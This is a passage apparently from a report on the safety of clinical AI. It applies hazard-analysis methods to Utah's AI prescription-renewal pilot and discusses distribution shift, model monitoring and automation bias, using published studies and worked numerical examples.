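| Patient | Take the drug, stop or ask for help | Symptoms, advice from her doctors |

Even this simple table shows a gap. The patient's usual doctor and any hospital that treats her also control her medication, because they can tell her to stop taking a drug, but under the agreement the system does not receive their notes. If they prescribe a different dose, the system can find the new prescription in her history, but it may miss an instruction to stop, because that may not create a new prescription.

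### Unsafe renewals and their causes

In the third step, the analyst takes each action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the action "renew", the results might include these:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The system cannot read a worn label and refuses to renew apixaban, which prevents blood clots. The patient runs out and has a stroke. |
| Taken when unsafe | The system renews metformin, a diabetes drug, after a hospital doctor told the patient to stop it. |
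| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The system renews clopidogrel, which makes bleeding more likely, before finding out that the patient has an operation next week. |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The system keeps renewing prednisone, a steroid, although a doctor prescribed it for one short course. |

The last type applies to actions that continue over time, so the analyst considers the whole series of renewals instead of a single one.

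The same four questions apply to the other controllers. A physician could approve a renewal because the system's summary omits a recent illness. The state office could end advance review because physicians nearly always agreed with the system, although neither had the patients' blood test results. An FMEA of the software would not identify the state office's decision as a hazard, because officials make that decision, not the software.

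The fourth step is to explain why a controller might act unsafely. Suppose a woman of 74 has taken metformin for years. Her kidneys remove the drug, and if they work poorly, it can build up and contribute to a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. During a hospital stay for an infection, a test shows that her kidneys have become much weaker. A doctor tells her to stop taking metformin until her own doctor has repeated the test. She goes home exhausted, forgets the instruction, and asks Doctronic's system to renew the drug when the bottle is nearly empty.

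Several different causes could lead the system to approve her request:

- It lacks the information. Her prescription history shows regular supplies of metformin, and she doesn't mention the hospital because she thinks the infection is over.
- It has the information but draws the wrong conclusion. She mentions "a bit of kidney trouble", and the system treats this as an old problem that has gone away.
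- It makes the right decision but the decision has no effect. The system passes her case to a physician, who sees the same incomplete answers and approves the renewal.
- Two controllers conflict. Her usual doctor's prescription is still active, while the hospital doctor's instruction exists only in a letter.

The causes also need different remedies. Access to hospital letters would help with the first and perhaps the last. For the second, Doctronic could require a physician's review whenever a patient on metformin mentions her kidneys, but this would help with the third only if the physician could also see her test results. Doctronic could also, with very little effort, ask the patient directly whether anyone has told her to stop or pause the drug. The question might remind her of the instruction, but her answer would still depend on her memory.

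### Renewal without the full health record

The missing hospital letter illustrates the problem that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined in its May memorandum. A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient has collected. A full health record can also contain blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, allergic reactions and letters from hospitals. The Office acknowledges that a drug may still look active in the pharmacy record after a doctor has stopped it, and that such gaps matter most in the care of chronic disease, which the pilot provides.

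The Office considered three options. The first would require Doctronic to obtain either the patient's record or her agreement to a free telehealth appointment before the system renewed any prescription. The second would require Doctronic to recommend both, but let the patient decline and record her reasons. The third would leave the pilot unchanged. The Office recommended the second option because it expected the first to add little safety, considered the information available under the second comparable to that behind several conventional kinds of renewal, and valued the data that the pilot could produce. It also noted that the first option would, among other drawbacks, make access harder for patients who have no regular doctor or whose records Doctronic cannot retrieve. These patients may be the ones who would gain most from the service.

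The concern about access is reasonable, but the comparison with other renewals is less convincing. The Office notes that pharmacists in Utah can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission, but it acknowledges that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know her history.

The argument about safety depends largely on the permitted list, which the Office says already excludes the drugs for which full records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. The Office's own examples weaken this argument by showing that test results matter for some drugs still on the list. It names a kidney test as relevant to metformin, and it sensibly proposes requiring blood test results for patients who take apixaban or chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

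The chosen option might not protect the woman taking metformin if she declined both the record search and the appointment. The strictest option would not fully protect her either. If she chose the telehealth appointment, the physician would be more likely to learn about the hospital stay but might not see the letter.

### Adapted HAZOP guide words

A HAZOP team would apply its guide words to the flows of information and decisions in the renewal service. The table below combines three guide words from SHARD, the version of HAZOP for computer-based systems, with three that Chambers added for AI. The protections come from the agreement.

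| Guide word | Deviation | Protection | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The system skips its question about new medicines | A language model reviews every conversation | It may overlook the same question |
| Late | A physician answers after the patient has taken her last tablet | Urgent cases receive immediate attention | A routine case can become urgent over a weekend |
| Value | The system renews for 90 days when 30 would be safer | Limits on renewals of each drug | The limit may not suit this patient |
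| Misinterpretation | The system reads 25 micrograms of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, as 125 | Comparison with prescription history | The history may be incomplete |
| Overconfidence | The system attributes dizziness to a cold and approves a blood pressure drug | The patient or pharmacist can ask for a physician | Neither may see any reason to ask |
| Drift | Doctors adopt a new guideline but the system follows the old one | Regular updates, monthly sampling | The sample may include few of the patients affected |

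"Overconfidence" can affect escalation. The system passes a case to a physician if it detects a complication or conflicting information. When it misunderstands a case and is sure of its answer, that misunderstanding can also prevent the escalation. The team should therefore not treat escalation as a barrier that fails independently, the way it might treat the flow monitor on the morphine pump.

Guide words are quicker to apply than STPA and produce specific situations that a developer can test. Doctronic could photograph worn labels, for example, and count how often the system misreads the dose. But the team can only apply the words to flows it has identified. The agreement does not describe any flow of information from a hospital to the system when a doctor stops a drug, so a team that worked only from the agreement could complete every row without asking about that flow.

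### One hazard in five stages

Sebin and Sebin (2026) offer a pathway with five stages: upstream vulnerability, system behaviour, human handling, decision and harm. It suits a team that has already found a hazard and wants to see where it could stop the harm. For the woman taking metformin, the stages might look like this:

1. **Upstream vulnerability:** The system relies on a prescription history that doesn't include the hospital's instruction to stop.
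2. **System behaviour:** The system finds regular supplies and no reported problem, so it recommends renewal.
3. **Human handling:** A physician reads the same information and agrees. In the later phases, no physician sees the case before the drug is dispensed, and the pharmacist may have no reason to question it.
4. **Decision:** The renewal takes effect, and the woman collects another 90 days' supply.
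5. **Harm:** The drug builds up in her body and she becomes seriously ill.

Separating the system's behaviour from the decision makes the physician's role easier to assess. In the first phase, the physician can stop a wrong recommendation from becoming a wrong renewal, but only by noticing something the system missed, for example by asking why a 74-year-old woman has no recent kidney test. For this barrier to work, the team should give the physician more information than the system had, or at least time to ask for it.

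The pathway also shows that the sampling in the third phase would give the patient little protection. Suppose 10 of 10,000 renewals involve a drug that a hospital has stopped. If reviewers sample 5 to 10 per cent of renewals, they will on average see at most one of the ten, and they may approve it for the same reason the system did. Because they review monthly, a patient could have taken the drug for weeks before they reached her case. Sampling could still help later patients if it led Doctronic to correct the cause.

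Real events are less orderly than a sequence of five stages. The woman might feel ill and stop taking the drug, or call her doctor and learn of the mistake. The pathway also does not prompt the team to look for the opposite hazard, in which a patient runs out of a drug because the system refused to renew her prescription.

### What each method found and missed

The methods gave different results on the Utah example:

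| Method | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | No channel for an instruction to stop; officials could relax review on weak evidence | Which drugs are most dangerous; how often errors occur |
| Adapted HAZOP | Misread labels, late answers, failure to escalate | The missing channel from the hospital |
| Five-stage pathway | Points at which to stop one harmful renewal; a reviewer with the same information as the system | Hazards outside the chosen chain |

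Another analyst might have filled in this table differently. For instance, the HAZOP would have included the missing channel if someone on the team had worked in a hospital and insisted on adding it.

None of the methods picked out flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat that was on Utah's list. It can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms, especially in people with damaged hearts, but an analyst has to know this already to spot the hazard. Clinical experts reviewed the list before the launch and had several drugs removed, but not flecainide. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recommended removing flecainide after members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards publicly raised concerns about several drugs. The first experts may have missed the danger or considered it acceptable. Either way, involving more clinicians changed the result without any new method.

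### Evidence on how well the methods work

Research on hospital teams also suggests that the failures an FMEA finds depend on who carries it out. In *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2009), two teams separately analysed the use of the same two antibiotics, and most of the failures on one team's list did not appear on the other's. Two teams are too few to show how large such differences usually are, but a hospital that relies on one FMEA should not assume that the resulting list is complete.

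The choice between FMEA and STPA may make less difference than their advocates expect. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (Sulaman et al., 2019) applied both to the same collision avoidance system for cars and obtained similar results. But that was only one system, and its task was fairly clear. A service that depends on hospitals, pharmacists and patients' memories gives STPA more opportunity to find problems outside the software.

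Engineers designed these methods to prevent accidents, but the methods can also reveal ethical hazards, such as unfair treatment. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani and colleagues, 2023) applied FMEA and STPA to software that generates images from text. It found social and ethical hazards as well as technical ones by examining how people prepared the data, combined the models and used the product. In Utah, analysts might similarly check whether the system refuses patients who speak little English more often than others, or whether those without a regular doctor receive less careful review. People would still have to decide how much unfairness is acceptable.

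As with the trail chatbot, the number of hazards a team lists is a poor measure of success, because the team can lengthen the list by dividing hazards more finely. It also matters whether the developer acts on the hazards.

None of these studies followed a product into use to see whether the analysis reduced harm. Such a study would be difficult, because serious injuries are rare and developers who analyse hazards thoroughly may also be more careful in other ways. Utah could still run a modest test. Before the second phase, separate teams could apply each method and list the hazards they find. The state could then compare their lists with the complaints and harmful outcomes that Doctronic must report, and with the renewals that pharmacists refer to physicians. This would show which problems the teams had foreseen, but measuring any reduction in harm would also require a comparable service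 that had not used the methods.

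## Errors when conditions differ from the training data

A developer trains and tests a system on past cases. Users then apply it later, to other people and often in other places. These differences, called distribution shift, can make the system's answers less accurate or less useful even though the software has not changed.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x be what the system receives, such as a scan or a claimant's file, and let y be the correct answer. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of the two, and it is the product of two parts:

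P(x, y) = P(y|x) × P(x)

P(x) describes how often each kind of input arrives, and P(y|x) is the probability of each answer for a given input. A model that reads scans in effect estimates P(y|x), usually most accurately for the kinds of scan that were common in the training data.

The inputs shift if P(x), the distribution of inputs, changes but P(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input, does not. Suppose a program learned to recognise skin cancer from photographs of office workers, and a clinic for retired farmers starts using it. A mark with a given appearance is as likely to be cancer as before, but the farmers have many more rough, sun-damaged patches, which were rare in the training photographs. The program estimates P(y|x) poorly for these patches, so it makes more errors at the clinic. The move would do no harm if the program had learned P(y|x) perfectly for every possible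 mark.

The outcome can also become more or less common. Splitting the joint distribution the other way, as P(x|y) × P(y), shows the effect. Influenza causes the same fever and cough in July as in January, so P(x|y) stays the same. But far fewer people have influenza in July, so P(y) is lower, and someone with a fever and cough is less likely to have it.

Finally, the relation between input and answer can change. If a legislature decides that two people count as a couple only after living together for two years, the welfare software will receive the same files as before, but the right answer to some of them will change. P(y|x) also changes in the influenza example, but there anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct for it, whereas nobody can work out the effect of a new law or a new treatment on P(y|x) from the old data.

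Real shifts often combine a change in the inputs with a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The EuroSCORE model predicts a heart surgery patient's risk of dying in hospital. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted an average risk of 5.6 per cent, and 4.1 per cent of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6 per cent, but only 2.8 per cent died. The rise in predicted risk suggests that the inputs had shifted because surgeons were operating on frailer patients, and the fall in deaths suggests that the relation had also changed because surgery had become safer for any given patient.

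### The effect of a fall in prevalence

A model's sensitivity is the share of ill people for whom it raises an alarm, and its specificity is the share of healthy people for whom it does not. Suppose both are 90 per cent, and a hospital uses the model on 1,000 patients:

| | 10% of patients ill | 2% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 20 |
| True alarms | 90 | 18 |
| Healthy patients | 900 | 980 |
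| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 50% | About 16% |

The model has not changed, but its users now get more than five false alarms for every true one. By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of illness by nine, because it is nine times as likely for an ill patient as for a healthy one (90 per cent against 10). Odds of 1 to 9 therefore become 1 to 1, but odds of 1 to 49 become only 9 to 49. The absence of an alarm is more reassuring than before, because the share of patients without an alarm who are ill falls from 1.2 to 0.2 per cent.

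Something similar happened in the US Veterans Health Administration, which uses an algorithm called Care Assessment Needs to estimate the probability that a veteran will go into hospital or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied it to the records of 7.2 million veterans. Between the first and last years of the study, the share who went into hospital or died within 90 days fell from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent. The share of high-risk flags that were correct fell from 18.3 to 14.3 per cent, which the researchers estimate meant 18,288 more false alarms. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), which sets out the five-stage pathway, cites this work as one of two long-term studies of drift.

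The algorithm ranks veterans and flags the top tenth, regardless of how many are ill. In both the first year and the last, it found about 48 per cent of the veterans who went on to have the outcome. If it had found exactly the same percentage in both years, the fall in prevalence alone would have reduced the share of correct flags to about 14.4 per cent, which accounts for nearly all of the decline.

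The decline came mostly with the pandemic, and the researchers found no significant drift before it. The word "prevalence" is slightly misleading here, since some veterans may have been as ill as before but stayed at home because hospitals were full or frightening. If so, the relation between illness and admission had changed for them, and some of the "false alarms" were about people who did need care.

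Managers would have missed the effect of the shift if they had watched only the share of high-risk veterans who received a palliative care visit. Several offices tracked this figure, which fell only from 2.9 to 2.8 per cent between 2018 and 2020. But among the high-risk veterans who received a visit, the share whom the algorithm had flagged wrongly rose from 61 to 69 per cent.

### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

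Researchers usually use the area under the curve (AUC) to summarise how well a model ranks people by risk. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is a separate property. A model is well calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 20 per cent risk, about 20 per cent have the outcome. If all of a well-calibrated model's predicted risks doubled, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but the predictions would be about twice the observed rates.

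A shift in conditions often damages calibration first. Van Calster and colleagues summarise a study by Davis and colleagues of models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in veterans' hospitals. The researchers built the models on admissions from 2003 and tested them on later years up to 2012. The AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, but kidney injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 per cent of admissions and the models increasingly overestimated the risk. A more recent study of kidney-injury prediction, cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, found that drift varied and that updating the model could improve its performance.

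Hospitals that plan beds feel this directly, because they add up the predicted probabilities to estimate how many patients will need one. Two simulations on real emergency department records compared a model left unchanged with regularly retrained versions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* covered general admissions, and *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* covered children. The figures for the unchanged models were:

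| Model | AUC | Error in predicted beds per day |
|---|---|---|
| General admissions, training data and then six-year average | 0.860, then 0.875 | 0.04, then 7.42 |
| Children's admissions, 2019 and then 2024 | 0.852, then 0.799 | 2.73, then 10.6 |

The general model's AUC rose even as its bed forecasts got much worse, so a hospital that checked only AUC would have concluded that the model was improving.

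Moving a model to another place can have the same effect as the passage of time. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a thyroid cancer model that reached an AUC of nearly 0.90 at a second site, but only 61 patients had the outcome for every 100 that the model predicted.

Poor calibration does not always matter, though. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) followed models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury over several years. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but this did not reduce the models' clinical usefulness in an analysis that weighed correct alarms against false ones. A doctor who acts on any risk above 10 per cent will act whether the model estimates 40 per cent or 60.

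### Reliance on incidental cues

The program that told wolves from huskies by the snow had learned a pattern that held in its training photographs but not elsewhere. X-rays contain similar cues, such as the small markers that radiographers place on the plate to show left and right. These markers differ between hospitals.

A developer might collect 1,000 chest X-rays from a lung hospital, where 80 per cent of patients have pneumonia, and 1,000 from a general clinic, where 5 per cent do. Suppose a program used only the marker identifying where each X-ray was taken, and labelled every lung hospital X-ray as pneumonia and every clinic X-ray as healthy. It would correctly classify 800 of the first group and 950 of the second, an accuracy of 87.5 per cent. It would score about as well on test images from the same two hospitals. At the clinic alone, it would be 95 per cent accurate but would miss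 every case of pneumonia. At a third hospital with a different marker, its answers could be anything.

A trained model would probably use both the marker and some real signs of disease, which would make the problem harder to find. It would do somewhat worse at the third hospital, and staff might blame difficult patients or poor images.

One simple test is to remove the evidence the model should be using. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) did this with models that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. One of them, SlideChat, lost no detectable accuracy when it received no slide or the wrong slide, so it must have relied on other cues, such as the wording of the questions and answers. The test can expose a model that ignores the image completely, but a model that uses both the tissue and an irrelevant cue would lose some accuracy and might appear to pass.

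### Confident output on unfamiliar cases

A model applies the pattern it has learned even to inputs far outside its training data, and its confidence often increases with the distance. Suppose a simple model trained on adults gives a patient with a heart rate of 90 beats a minute a 10 per cent chance of serious infection, and doubles the odds for every further ten beats. If someone enters the record of a healthy newborn with a heart rate of 150, which is normal at that age, the odds double six times, from 1:9 to 64:9, and the model reports an 88 per cent chance of serious infection. A user cannot tell from this figure that the training data contained no babies.

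Many models also have no output for "none of these". A classifier whose only labels are "pneumonia" and "healthy lungs" must divide a total probability of 100 per cent between them, even if the image shows a broken rib or a dog.

Examinations can test how models handle unfamiliar conditions if the examiner removes the right answer from some questions. Recent language models do extremely well on ordinary questions. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6 and 97.2 per cent on Japan's national medical examination. But Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, note that such scores do not show whether a model reasons or exploits statistical patterns, and that the difference matters when a case is new. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on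 Polish Medical Exams* (2026) included questions altered so that no option was correct and the model should abstain. Accuracy dropped substantially for every model except Med-Phi, which improved on the Polish questions but not on the English ones. The paper suggests that this improvement may be an artefact of the testing method.

A nurse who saw "88 per cent" beside the newborn's name would probably dismiss it, because she can see that the patient is a baby. She is using knowledge from outside the task, which a model built only to score infections does not have. People can also sense that a case is odd before they can explain why, and they can ask a colleague or order another test. They do not do this reliably, and a doctor who has seen 30 patients with influenza in one day may assume that the 31st, who has meningitis, has influenza too. But the doctor has a chance of noticing, whereas a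 model can abstain on an unusual input only if somebody has built a separate check for such inputs and a rule for abstaining.

### Language models and small changes of wording

Rewording a question changes the input x but not the correct answer y, so it is a convenient way to test how a language model handles a small shift. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that models often change their answers.

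*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that answer questions about breast X-rays. Rewording the questions changed 5 to 22 per cent of answers about BI-RADS category, the scale on which radiologists grade suspicion of cancer, and 3 to 38 per cent of answers about breast density. Accuracy barely changed, because most changes were from one wrong answer to another. Similarly, paraphrasing in the pathology study changed 8 to 23 per cent of answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy.

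An ordinary test would therefore miss the problem. If rewording turns 80 right answers out of 1,000 into wrong ones and 80 wrong ones into right ones, the score is the same, but 160 patients have a different result. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* calls such instability "disqualifying" in the clinic. That seems too strong as a general rule, since two pathologists can disagree about the same slide. But users are less likely to notice a model's instability than a disagreement between pathologists, because they will seldom ask the model the same question twice.

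Changing the answer options has a larger effect than rewording. In the mammography study, shuffling the options changed more answers than rewording did. In the pathology study, moving them lowered accuracy, and substituting "none of the above" lowered it drastically. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) also found large drops after changes to the order of the options or the format of the prompt. It argues that prior exposure to the test cannot explain these drops, since a model that had memorised an answer should still recognise it after the options were shuffled.

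Clinical questions do not come with four lettered options, so these results are better evidence about how much to trust examination scores than about errors in a clinic. Tests that use misleading context or leading questions are more realistic. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, two versions of GPT-4.1 and two medical models. When follow-up messages added misleading context, accuracy fell by more than 30 per cent on average relative to the baseline. Wallace (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave models the same expert-chosen documents but framed the patient's question positively or negatively. The framing shifted the answers, so a worried patient and a hopeful one could come away with different impressions of the same evidence.

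These effects may be larger or smaller in newer models. The Claude and GPT models in the multi-turn study date from 2025. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), which also found that small changes to prompts reduced accuracy, tested older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. A developer should therefore repeat such tests on the model it intends to sell.

The buyer should also repeat its tests whenever the model changes. An updated model may well be better on average, but the earlier results describe only the old one. If a company builds a triage service on another firm's language model and the supplier replaces that model, patients may get different answers to the same questions. Conventional devices change too. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of radiology AI devices approved in the United States, which found that 44.9 per cent had received software-version updates. The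 analysis also found links between software defects, recalls and adverse events.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18 per cent of all hospitalisations but missed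 67 per cent of those with sepsis. Only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time, or 7 per cent of the sepsis cases.

Distribution shift does not explain the whole gap. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. Epic and the researchers were therefore partly measuring different outcomes. The first model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so this input can make a model look accurate without giving the doctor any new information. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that later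 validations elsewhere found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

The pandemic meanwhile caused a sudden shift. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Patient numbers fell by 35 per cent, but daily alerts rose by 43 per cent. At Michigan, the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many. The nurses noticed the problem without any statistical monitoring, but only because alerts had increased. If alerts had fallen instead, staff might simply have thought the wards were calmer.

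Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It was better than the first version everywhere, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But it still varied considerably between sites, even after each had adjusted it:

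| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among visits analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases. Michigan's alarms were only about half as likely as Emory's to be correct. Prevalence cannot explain this difference, because sepsis was slightly more common at Michigan, which should have made its alarms more reliable. The researchers suggest that Michigan's patients were more complex and that the model is better at recognising infections patients arrive with than those they develop in hospital.

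By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first, which is the version the 2021 figures describe.

### Decisions that alter later data

When doctors act on a model's predictions, they change the records used to judge or retrain it. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of blood results would die without early treatment. The model flags all 100, doctors treat them early, and only ten die. In the new records, the pattern is therefore linked to a 10 per cent risk of death. If a developer retrains the model on these records, it may no longer flag such patients, and more of them could die.

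Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai simulated the use of predictive models with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions (ACP Internist, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023). According to HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*, a model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity after a single retraining, with sensitivity held at 90 per cent. Another model for predicting deaths lost 8 to 15 per cent because it was developed after the hospital had started using a model for kidney injury. Using one model can therefore spoil the data for another. These were simulations, so the losses depend on the researchers' assumptions about how often doctors would follow the predictions and how well the treatment would work.

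A model can also influence whether a case meets the definition of the outcome it predicts. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and the alert can then count as a correct prediction. The study also left out patients with sepsis whom nobody treated.

A small example shows how much this could distort the results. Of 100 patients who really have sepsis, the model flags 60, and their doctors treat them all. Doctors recognise another 20 without an alert, and nobody treats the last 20. The records will show 80 cases, of which the model flagged 60, so its sensitivity will appear to be 75 per cent instead of 60. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that such effects may have inflated the model's accuracy. They were somewhat reassured that the recorded rate of sepsis did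 not change significantly after the new version arrived, and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

### Comparing the inputs

The quickest way to look for shift is to compare the inputs a system receives now with those in its training data, because this does not require knowing any outcomes. Kolla and colleagues divided the change in each input's average by its standard deviation and treated a result above 0.1 as a notable shift. If the average age of patients rose from 60 to 62, with a standard deviation of 16 years, the result would be 0.125. Hospitals can also count alerts. University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* recommends investigating a surge, because shift may have made the model less accurate.

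A change in the inputs does not prove that the predictions are worse. During the pandemic, hospitals cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average and more of them may have deserved an alert. Kolla's team found large shifts in 19 inputs, including telehealth use and hospital stays. But when they retrained the algorithm without these inputs, its performance drifted as much as before.

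The comparison can also miss a dangerous change. Suppose 10 per cent of patients take one drug and 10 per cent take another, and doctors used to avoid prescribing them together but now often prescribe both. Neither percentage has changed, so separate charts of the two drugs would look normal even if the combination were harmful. Comparing inputs also cannot reveal when the correct answer changes but the inputs do not, as with a new law or dosing guideline.

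### Tracking calibration and outcomes

Comparing predictions with what later happened is more direct. A hospital can add up the predicted risks for a month and divide the total by the number of actual cases. This would have shown that by 2011 EuroSCORE was predicting 2.7 deaths for every one that occurred. It would also have revealed the error in the veterans' algorithm, whose average predicted risk was 3.7 per cent in both the first and last years although the actual rate had dropped to 3.0 per cent. Overestimates for some patients can cancel out underestimates for others, so the hospital should also do this calculation separately for high-risk and low-risk patients, and for different groups of people.

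The method takes longer to reveal a fault when outcomes take longer to appear. If a missed lung tumour typically comes to light after 18 months and the system reads 100 scans a week, it will read about 7,800 scans between the start of a new fault and the first evidence of it. A hospital can shorten the delay by asking radiologists to reread some scans immediately, but this measures how often the system agrees with radiologists rather than how often it is right about disease.

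Sometimes a system's own decision prevents anyone from learning the outcome. Suppose a program examines photographs of 1,000 skin marks and recommends a biopsy for 100, of which 40 prove to be cancer. The clinic knows that 40 per cent of the recommendations were correct, but not how many of the other 900 marks are cancer. The program has found 89 per cent of the cancers if it missed five, but only half if it missed 40.

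The clinic could biopsy a random tenth of the unflagged marks to find out. If there were five cancers among the 900, it would find one only about half the time. If there were 40, it would expect to find about four. The sample could therefore reveal a severe decline but not a moderate one, and about 90 people, nearly all healthy, would have had a biopsy. Random checks are easier to justify when they do little harm, as when an insurer has a person reconsider a random tenth of refused claims.

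### Re-running fixed test cases

A buyer can also keep a set of cases with known answers and run them through the system every month. Because the cases and answers stay the same, any change in the score must come from the software or from random variation in its output. The buyer can estimate that variation by running each case several times. This method works well for detecting a supplier's update, and it gives a result the same day.

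A small set of test cases can easily miss a rare fault. If an update makes a system give the wrong answer in one case out of every 200, a random set of 200 cases will include no affected cases more than a third of the time. A language model may also answer the stored questions correctly but fail when a real patient uses different words. The buyer should therefore keep several wordings of each case and count changed answers as well as wrong ones.

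The method also cannot detect outside changes, such as the lower maximum dose of the heart drug. Clinicians could add recent cases each year and answer them without seeing the system's output. If they kept the old cases as a separate set, the hospital could tell whether a fall in the score came from the software or from the new patients and guidelines.

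## What happens when professionals defer to the system

Many of the errors described so far would do no harm if a professional caught them in time, so hospitals, law firms and agencies often have someone review the system's output before acting on it. But reviewers tend to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence and to miss problems the system did not flag, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of physicians who use AI and traces the concept to aviation research.

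### Following wrong advice and missing what was not flagged

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a clinician follows incorrect advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the software did not prompt her.

A radiologist makes an error of commission if she orders a biopsy because software marked a harmless blood vessel on a chest scan as a tumour. She makes an error of omission if the software leaves a real tumour unmarked and she misses it too, although she would have seen it without the software.

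Errors of omission take much more work to prevent. A radiologist can check a mark made by the software by looking closely at one spot, but to find a tumour the software missed, she has to read the whole scan as carefully as if she had no software, so it saves her very little time.

An eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes measured errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may differ in an ordinary clinic. But *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier work in which wrong prompts also made readers miss cancers they had detected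 unaided.

### The reviewer as a barrier

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and a reviewer working alone would miss 10 per cent of the errors. If the two fail independently, 0.5 per cent of cases will contain an error that nobody catches. But if the reviewer sees the system's answer and accepts 60 per cent of its errors, the figure is 3 per cent, six times as high. For 10,000 cases, and assuming that she accepts every correct output, the results are:

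| | Independent reviewer | Deferential reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 500 | 500 |
| Errors caught | 450 | 200 |
| Errors not caught | 50 | 300 |
| Agreement with the system | 95.5% | 98% |

The deferential reviewer is still useful because she removes 200 errors. But a risk analyst who assumed independence would expect 50 harmful decisions when there would actually be 300.

The last row shows why agreement is a poor measure of safety. The worse reviewer agrees with the system more often, so a manager who looked only at agreement would prefer her. Likewise, the 91 per cent agreement in the Utah pilot does not show what share of the wrong renewals the physicians caught.

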